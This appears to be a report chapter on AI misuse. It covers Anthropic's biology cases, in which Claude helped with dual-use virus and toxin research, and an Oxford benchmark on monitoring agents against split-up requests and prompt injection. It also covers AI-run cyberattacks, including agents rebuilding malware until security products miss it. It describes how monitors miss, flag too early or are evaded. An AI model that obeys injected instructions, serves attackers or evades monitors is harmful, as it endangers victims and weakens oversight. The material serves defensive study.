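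A third group of requests concerned relatives of the smallpox virus. They came from one customer of a reseller, which passed messages to Claude for more than a dozen unrelated people. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistics and the fallback plans. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers let the work through. The same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen what makes such a virus dangerous. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to internet addresses also used by a batch of accounts it had already banned.

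The other two researchers were designing molecules on computers. One built a catalogue of venom components, and software to generate improved versions, to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some entries act on the same targets as paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude, asking it to describe some of the proteins vaguely. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed either project. Its classifier hardly interfered with them, and the company says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

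WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press story, gives a more favorable impression than the cases support. Anthropic banned the accounts after finding them, but before that its classifiers had stopped the requests in only one case and steered the user to weaker models in another. In the other three, the scientists largely got the help they wanted.

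The descriptions allow only a rough sorting of that help.

| Research | Knowledge | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-borne virus | None reported | None reported; classifier blocked the application | Editing later write-ups; writing code for the platform |
| Bird flu | Drawing on scientific literature | Designing the study, interpreting and ranking experiments | Analysing data, editing |
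| Smallpox relatives | Some information, not described | Hypothesis, experimental design, fallback plans | Drafting the whole application |
| Venoms | Unclear | Unclear | Helping to build the catalogue and software |
| Toxins | Unclear | Unclear | Helping with the redesign and writing progress reports |

For the venom and toxin projects, Anthropic does not separate what Claude contributed from what the researcher already knew or had decided. The grant application for research on smallpox relatives is difficult for a different reason. An application is itself a plan, so a model that writes one is both planning the research and doing part of the scientist's work. None of the execution was lab work.

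It is also unclear how much uplift AI provided. A trained virologist can write a grant application without AI, so it may have saved them a few weeks, whereas it might give a novice a new ability. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts who saw the lowering of barriers for less skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. The five cases mostly involve people who had already cleared those barriers.

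### A purpose that may not be in the text

Data filtering and unlearning would have done little here, because these users already had most of the knowledge. Reading their requests more carefully might not have helped much either, because a medicine and a weapon can require the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help isolating those parts would look much the same from someone who wanted the poison.

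Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difficulty exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{weapon}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{medicine}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{weapon})}{P(\text{medicine})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{weapon})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{medicine})}$$

The left side is the odds, after reading the request, that the project is for a weapon. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading it. The last fraction compares how likely a weapon maker and a medical researcher would be to write those words. If both are equally likely to write them, that fraction is 1 and reading the request doesn't change the odds. A better classifier can estimate the fraction more accurately, but if the true value is 1, even a perfect estimate can't help the reader tell the weapon maker from the researcher.

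Real requests will rarely be so balanced, and a long record may contain hints, such as the request to keep the proteins vague. But a careful attacker can push the fraction towards 1 by imitating ordinary research. Anthropic regards an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

Scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation behind a large secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could truthfully answer every question from an AI company without revealing that the work was for weapons.

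Evidence about purpose therefore has to come partly from outside the conversation. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the five descriptions cannot show what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications and interests, their institutions, their funding and any other evidence that the country had an active programme. The scientists volunteered some of this information in the conversations. But a user who expects scrutiny can leave it out or lie, so it is much stronger evidence when someone has checked it independently.

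Even checked facts can be ambiguous. Koblentz notes that the US military also funds infectious disease research, to protect its troops, and that the pathogens in these cases are current public health threats that scientists have good reason to study. Disguising one's location could indicate a secret programme or just a wish to use the best tools available. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

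Anthropic's own figures somewhat support this more innocent reading. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though the company doesn't say how many. A link to such an institution is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a poor basis for concluding that someone is building a weapon.

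Checking identities and institutions is less reliable when the suspect is a government, because the institution that vouches for a scientist may be the one running the weapons programme. Many Biopreparat staff would have passed an identity check. Oversight by people independent of that institution would be stronger evidence, but an AI company can hardly arrange it in a country where it does no business.

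Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from places where it isn't available. That was much easier to establish than what their molecules were for, which Anthropic did not have to settle before acting. The same rule would also exclude a colleague at the same site who was working on a vaccine.

### Whether to block when nobody can tell

The argument for blocking anyway is that the possible harm is very large, which is why Anthropic restricted Fable 5 so broadly at launch. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. If even a tiny fraction of dual-use projects feed these programmes, withholding the best model from all such projects could be justified.

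Some research can cause harm even when the researcher has good intentions. A virus altered to spread more easily can escape from a laboratory, and Anthropic mentions damaging accidents as one of its concerns about the bird flu work. The risk of an accident seems the strongest reason for blocking in that case, because it exists whatever the researcher intended.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomed Anthropic's cases as real evidence in a debate that too often relies on hypotheticals. Stiefel thinks dual-use research should continue, with safeguards and monitoring, and urges readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. Stiefel also sees clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The cyberattacks and fraud elsewhere in Anthropic's publication support that claim, but Anthropic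 itself does not go that far about the biology cases.

Blocking also has drawbacks, which fall mostly on honest scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users of Fable 5 had harmless requests refused and sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the August update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology or drug development. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists later that month, biologists and chemists could use only the less capable Opus models.

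Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic describes as typical. These are the developer's own results on 12 targets, and a working design is a long way from a medicine, but the loss to researchers without access to the model looks substantial.

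John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised another objection, telling the Associated Press that it is uncomfortable for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic or deliberative oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but objected that all of this was voluntary, since no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. In an interview with Bettelheim and Owens, he called for national security reviews of the most powerful models. Public rules would answer part of Thickstun's objection, but officials would be no better than companies at guessing the purpose of an ambiguous request.

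One company can do little by refusing, as the platform that served the virologists also shows. A blocked scientist may get the answer elsewhere, and the company can then no longer see the work. Anthropic values being able to see it, and argues that AI providers can notice risky research that governments would otherwise miss.

### What changed in the newer models

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The safeguards on those models therefore focused on novices. Anthropic can no longer say this about its recent models, so it has restricted a much wider range of dual-use research on them, most notably on Fable 5. None of the five biology cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

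The wider restrictions might not have prevented the case involving smallpox relatives. Opus 5, which takes over when Fable's biology classifiers fire, drafted that application. It may give less help than Fable would, but it can do much of a scientist's desk work.

Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot allow the benefits of frontier biology abilities while preventing the harm, and that the only safe way to offer these abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It has set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to its models with looser biology restrictions. It developed the access arrangements for Mythos 5.1 with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August.

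Anthropic also wants to keep enough data to detect misuse afterwards. The virologists' platform had used a service under which Anthropic stored no conversations, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Yet Anthropic allows eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 without data retention until a new system is ready. Under that system, conversations will stay on the customer's infrastructure, and the customer will do any human review by default. This protects an honest company's secrets, but it is little help if the customer is quietly passing on requests from people Anthropic has never checked.

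In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to give more American and foreign partners access. Scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve would presumably still have no access, even if they could document their work well.

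## Monitoring an agent's actions: the Oxford misuse benchmark

In the five biology cases, Claude mostly wrote text for scientists to use later, and a provider could not tell from the text alone what they would do with it. An agent does much of the work itself, so a provider can also watch its actions. This extra evidence is why agent monitoring is paired with execution uplift.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured whether such monitors notice misuse and whether they do so at a useful moment.

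### Divided requests and planted instructions

The benchmark covers two threats. In a decomposition attack, a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and the agent completes them without recognising the goal. In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest, but something the agent reads through a tool, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. The attacker then gets execution help from somebody else's agent and access to whatever files and accounts its owner has opened to it.

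Earlier work mostly studied these threats separately. Pramod and colleagues test them together because in both cases the harm happens only when the agent acts. An injected instruction, for example, does nothing if the agent ignores it. They therefore argue that a monitor should watch the agent's responses, wherever the danger came from. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) supports this for injected instructions. It found that agents that reason before acting decide to follow such an instruction while reasoning, not when they read it.

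### The transcripts and the monitors

The benchmark has 6,219 transcripts of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. The divided requests come from an existing dataset, and the injection transcripts begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo, an older test of injected instructions. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, wrote the rest.

| Group | Transcripts | Harmful | Harmless controls |
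|---|---|---|---|
| Divided requests | 1,165 | 582 | 583 ordinary tasks with several steps |
| Divided requests mixed with unrelated harmless ones | 582 | 582 | The same 583 tasks |
| Refusals | 1,644 | 0 | Copies of harmful transcripts that end with the agent refusing |
| Injected instructions | 2,828 | 1,881 | 947 in which the agent ignores the instruction and does the user's task |

The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general language models with different prompts. The other three used guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content. Two of these used Llama Guard 4 with different sets of rules, and one used Qwen3Guard. The configurations differed in how much of the conversation they read, how often they gave a score and what they judged. Each monitor scored from 1 to 10 and raised a flag when a score reached a chosen threshold.

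Two of the prompts are the most useful to compare because both monitors read the whole conversation. Under the first, the monitor judges content by assessing how malicious the tasks are when taken together. The monitor given the second prompt assesses how malicious the agent's current action is and treats everything else as context.

### The harm window

One transcript shows why timing matters. It has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, and a user who wants to steal financial data from a fictional company. The main events are:

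- At message 14, the agent drafts a phishing email, which is a message meant to trick employees into giving up their passwords.
- At message 25, it commits to sending the email to staff.
- At message 32, it sends the email.
- From message 41 to 44, it collects the replies and saves the passwords.
- At message 51, it logs in to the company's staff portal.
- At message 67, it announces that it will email the financial findings to the attacker.
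- At message 68, it makes the tool call that sends them.
- At message 71, it tells the user that the job is done.

The harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action to the tool call that carries out the overall goal. Here it covers messages 25 to 68. The email drafted at message 14 falls outside the window because it has not been sent and has not hurt anyone. A first flag at message 1 or 14 is early, and one at message 71 is late.

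Pramod and colleagues express the monitor's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{M,\theta}\; P\big(t^*(\theta)\in W \mid \text{harmful}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(t^*(\theta)<\infty \mid \text{harmless}\big)\le \alpha$$

$M$ is the monitor, $\theta$ is its threshold and $W$ is the harm window. $t^*(\theta)$ is the position of the first message the monitor flags, or infinity if it flags nothing. The aim is to maximise the chance that the first flag in a harmful transcript falls inside the window, while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless transcripts. The researchers set $\alpha$ at 10%.

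This measure gives the same credit for a flag anywhere in the window. A flag at message 25 would prevent the whole attack, while one at message 67 would come after the agent had collected passwords and entered the portal. The difference is smaller for injected instructions, where the median window is two messages long, than for divided requests, where it is ten.

Another benchmark, *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), had already scored timing in January. It counted how often a monitor's first flag came within three steps of an agent's first violation, in cases that included data theft. A guardrail with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the misbehaving agents, but only 23% of those flags came in time, about the same as random timing (24%). More than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. StepShield's window always closes after three steps,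 whereas the Oxford window has an end point tied to the harm.

### Judging actions and judging content

The benchmark's first measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which ignores timing. Each transcript gets the highest score that the monitor gave to any of its messages. AUC is then the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half:

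$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{harmful}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{harmful}} = S_{\text{harmless}})$$

The table shows results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The percentages are the shares of harmful transcripts each monitor caught with false positives at no more than 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, divided | AUC, injected | Divided, flagged at any point | Divided, first flag in window | Injected, first flag in window |
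|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message; its action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; its content | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% | 95% |
| Quotes that bear on the agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 50% | 90% |

Judging content works slightly better than judging actions on divided requests, but it is little better than guessing on injected instructions. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, and the harmful and harmless ones differ only in whether the agent obeyed it. The content monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 63%.

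In the brewing example, suppose someone slips a note into the malt delivery telling the worker to leave the customer's back door unlocked. An inspector who watches the worker can see whether the worker obeys, but one who only reads the paperwork finds the same note either way.

The guard models had a similar problem. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 on divided requests to 0.80 on injected instructions, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Their rules list types of harmful content but don't describe an agent obeying someone other than its user.

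The size of the collapse depends partly on what counts as a false positive. An injected instruction that the agent ignores is still an attempted attack, and a security team would probably want to know about it. But if a monitor stopped the agent whenever such an instruction appeared, anyone who could email the user could halt their work.

The advantage of judging actions also depends on which model the monitor uses. On injected instructions, the whole-conversation action monitor raised its first flag within the window 94% of the time with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 26% with a 2-billion-parameter one.

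### Most mistimed flags are early

All the monitors timed their flags poorly on divided requests. The best put its first flag in the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false positives. When they instead set thresholds in advance on a separate sample and averaged the results over 500 random splits, the monitor that works from quotes fell to 36% and the whole-conversation action monitor fell to 26%. The monitor that reads one message at a time scored 33%.

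Nearly all the mistimed flags came before the window, and at most 3% of harmful transcripts were flagged late. If a flag stops the agent, an early flag prevents an attack as surely as one inside the window, so the low scores do not mean that the monitors let most of the harm through. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. Two were on steps that were already harmful, which means the label was late, and one had no good justification.

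Early flags are a problem mainly because honest people do similar preparation. A company's security staff may draft a fake phishing email to train employees. Transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step give another measure of overreaction. On most models, the action monitors still flagged 28–48% of them, always before the agent had done anything harmful. The whole-conversation content monitor flagged 82–99% on the models where it had a usable threshold, and it usually scored the refusal at 8 or more out of 10. When an agent declines because a request looks like fraud, its refusal gives such a monitor more evidence of the user's intent. A flag on a refusal might help a provider find malicious customers, but it isn't needed to stop the agent.

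Letting the monitor ask a question can make early warnings less disruptive. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that can let an action proceed, pause the task for clarification or stop it. Training rewards asking when a risk first becomes visible and stopping when the harm is close. Across five safety benchmarks, the share of harmful cases the monitor caught exceeded the share of harmless cases it flagged by 53 percentage points. The gap for the next-best open system was 46.2 points, so the monitor is an improvement but still makes many errors.

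The 10% limit on false positives is also generous. When Gemma 4 was the monitor, a 2% limit left five of the six combinations of core monitor and threat without a usable threshold. If 1 agent run in 100,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier for conversations, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless runs would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every harmful run. It too would need a more accurate second check before human review.

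### Simulated tools and fixed transcripts

Gemma 4 simulated every tool in the benchmark, writing all the search results, email replies and login responses. Real tools return errors, irrelevant text and unexpected results, and a monitor that works on tidy simulated output may do worse on these. The benchmark also can't show how often such attacks would succeed, because the fictional employees sent their passwords only in text that Gemma 4 wrote. It measures time in messages, so it can't show how many minutes a flag would leave for someone to respond.

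Gemma knew the attacker's goal when it wrote the tool outputs, so it might have left clues that real tools would not. The researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without showing it the goal, and one monitor's AUC on the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This is some reassurance about clues that come from knowing the goal, though other clues may remain. The start of the harm window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labelled it for the divided requests, and a second model picked exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

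Fixed transcripts also can't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor. The researchers had a model reword parts of the transcripts, but it could not change the agent's actions. At most 5 of 40 reworded transcripts escaped detection in any test. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent is the adversary and its actions are designed to avoid detection. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten trials, at a 1% false-positive rate. An attacker who directs a live agent probably falls between these two cases.

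### Memory across requests and accounts

The Oxford monitors see all the divided requests because each transcript keeps them together. A real user can start a new conversation for each request, and a monitor that reads each conversation separately then cannot link the requests.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured this problem with questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weaker models get wrong. On 50 multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 answered only about 1% correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A weak model that could ask GPT-5 smaller, harmless-looking questions and combine the answers got about 51% right. The benchmark tests knowledge and reasoning without an agent, but an agent's work can be divided in the same way.

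An off-the-shelf guard model that read one request at a time was poor at detecting misuse, with an AUC of 0.60 on divided requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are easier to recognise. Training it on examples of both raised the AUC to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

The researchers then added a memory that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a model read them together whenever a new request arrived. With the trained guard model, this raised the AUC on divided requests only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which suggests that a memory helps most when the model reading it can work out how the requests fit together. False positives still rose considerably when harmless requests made up most of an attacker's history.

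A memory for each user also fails if the provider cannot tell that several accounts belong to the same person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works across accounts to address this. It scores each request as usual and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This check is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

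Brown and colleagues tested their new monitor on hacking tasks spread over many accounts, which an ordinary monitor caught only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 2–3%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate. With a hundred times as many, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with 1.5% false positives. The new monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and attacks would make up a far smaller share of a real provider's traffic than of either test. Brown and colleagues say their system helps but "does not solve" the problem. It also cannot detect requests an attacker sends to another provider.

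### When a flag comes too late

Reading a request shows what someone asked for, while monitoring the agent's actions also shows whether it obeyed and the combined effect of its steps so far. A monitor can also block a tool call before it runs. The evidence from actions matters most when the agent's owner is the victim, because the owner's requests are innocent. It is less useful for determining a user's purpose, since a security tester and a thief may direct an agent through the same steps.

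The time available to block a tool call can be very short. Gu and colleagues label the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm, and leave later steps out of their training data. In the phishing example, that step is message 68. By message 71, the financial data are in the attacker's inbox, and nobody can recall them. If the agent is flagged at that point, the provider can still ban the account, and the company can still change its passwords and warn the people affected.

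A late flag is more useful when the agent's work is only one part of the attack. Someone with a plan for growing a pathogen still has to buy materials and do the laboratory work, which may leave days or months for others to intervene. For data theft, the monitor has to check each tool call before it runs, even though it has the least evidence then and a false positive interrupts an honest user.

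## Cyberattacks carried out with AI agents: what account monitoring caught

The victims in the Oxford benchmark were simulated, but in September 2025 Anthropic found agents attacking real victims through accounts on its own service. It stopped them by monitoring accounts. Reviewing a customer's use over time is slower than checking each tool call, but gives the provider much more evidence.

### An espionage campaign run by agents

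Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the attack. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

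The group built software that ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People chose the targets. The agents surveyed each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where they could and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. At a few points they waited for a person's approval, such as before moving from survey to attack or when deciding which data to take. In a shorter article released with the report, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

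Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

This was almost entirely execution uplift. The group relied on widely available security tools and familiar methods, which a state espionage group presumably already knew how to use, so it mainly gained labour. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. The estimate appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the transcript of a US congressional hearing in December 2025.

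The Claude agents sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check their results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Two weeks to notice, ten days to respond

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system flagged it, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days they determined its extent, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. If detection took the full two weeks, the last accounts could have stayed open until about 24 days after the first confirmed activity.

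Graham said detection took so long because the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, convinced Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and divided the work into pieces that looked harmless separately. His written statement adds that these pieces were spread over many accounts, so a reviewer of one account would have seen only a fragment of the attack. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues tested addresses the same problem, and Anthropic says it is researching ways to investigate large distributed operations.

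Rob Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that two weeks was fast for a campaign so hard to detect, but slow compared with the attack itself. He bases part of this argument on a rate of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had already corrected to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. His argument still holds, since even one request per second would come to more than a million in two weeks.

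Lee also argues that the victims could not see the opening stages, which took place inside Anthropic's systems. This is only partly right, because an agent that scans a company's network leaves traces there. But researching a weakness and writing code to exploit it may leave no traces on that network, so an AI provider can sometimes notice an attack before its target can.

### How far to believe the account

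The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects complaints from many security specialists, chiefly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Anthropic didn't name the attackers' tools either. Graham later testified that the company had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers, but that did not help anyone else check Anthropic's account.

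Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how governments treat its competitors. That is a reason to want better evidence, but it does not show that the attack did not happen.

The academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly doubted that the AI was as autonomous as claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept because people had to correct the agents' mistakes, and she thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University said many of the details were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches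 at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed by the AI's role in coordinating them.

According to Graham's testimony, Anthropic attributed the campaign to China partly because of the network the attackers used and their choice of targets, and partly because the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and public holidays. The working hours suggest that people supervised the campaign fairly regularly, which fits Mitrokotsa's description of a hybrid operation. Still, all of this comes from Anthropic. The general outline seems credible, but the 80–90% figure is best read as a rough estimate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the two-week detection time.

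### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

One campaign is weak evidence about ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only those banned accounts with enough detail to analyse.

To compare the accounts, the researchers used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It lists 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting into a network or removing data from it, and techniques for achieving each one. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the methods used to entries in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

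| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers therefore used Claude to prepare attacks. Writing malware is execution uplift because the model does the work, but a person may still have to deploy the malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, the last activity in the table, in which an attacker already inside a network works towards its more valuable parts.

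Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding the components avoids this. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

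Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, so the two measures shared about 8% of their variation. The number of techniques an attacker used did no better, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. If a model can write the malware, an attacker no longer needs years of practice to obtain it.

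Lateral movement was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But Guru and colleagues expect this signal to fade as more attackers use AI inside their victims' networks. They think the lasting difference will be orchestration, the software an attacker builds around a model so that the results of each stage of an attack feed into the next without a person in between.

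The main example is the 2025 espionage campaign. It used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. It still received the maximum risk score of 100 because its agents chained those techniques together and chose many of the next steps themselves.

The evidence that skill is a weak guide is stronger than the evidence that orchestration is a good one. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts, and they argue mostly from one campaign. The score also includes the model's contribution, which makes a high score likely whenever agents do most of the work. More automation does not always mean worse harm. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it describes. Orchestration is probably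 a better guide to how many victims an attacker can handle at once than to how badly each will suffer.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's systems increased, while its use for phishing declined. These changes are consistent with attackers giving AI more of the work of a live intrusion, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise.

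### A Russian-linked group whose agents rebuilt its malware

The September 2026 report, which also contains the five biology cases, covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company warns that it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. None of the cyberattacks involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted models.

Anthropic calls one of the attackers GTG-20006 and says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes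 of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Agents worked at every stage, from drawing up target lists to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

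The most worrying part was that GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If one was, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until none detected it. Security products recognise much malicious software by known features, and once a product could recognise a tool, the tool's makers used to have to spend time and money changing it.

Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden of this contest onto defenders. The automation makes one kind of defence easier to defeat than before, but products that detect suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying thousands of emails, may be harder to evade by rebuilding the program.

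Account monitoring can interrupt this method because each round of rebuilding requires a capable model. If a provider closes the attackers' accounts, rebuilding stops until they find another model or another way in. Malware already installed on victims' machines keeps running in the meantime.

This account is easier to check than the one from 2025 because Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time, and Microsoft had described part of the same operation, involving compromised hotel Wi-Fi networks, in July 2026. Anthropic does not report how long the group had used Claude before anyone noticed.

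### Three hours and three weeks

The second set of attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic found several clusters of activity, which used different tools but had similar methods and aims.

The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Often, operators who did not understand a victim's systems gave an agent a general goal and let it work out what those systems contained. In these cases the agent provided planning uplift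 as well as execution uplift, because it decided which steps to take.

In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In several others they stole API keys, which are codes that let a company's software use an AI model at the company's expense. They then used one of these keys for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an online identity service and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation.

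| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates gain full control of one victim's cloud | About 3 hours |
| An affiliate copies login tokens for more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| Anthropic detects the 2025 espionage campaign | Within 2 weeks |
| Anthropic investigates that campaign and bans the accounts | 10 days |
| Attackers use one stolen API key | About 3 weeks |

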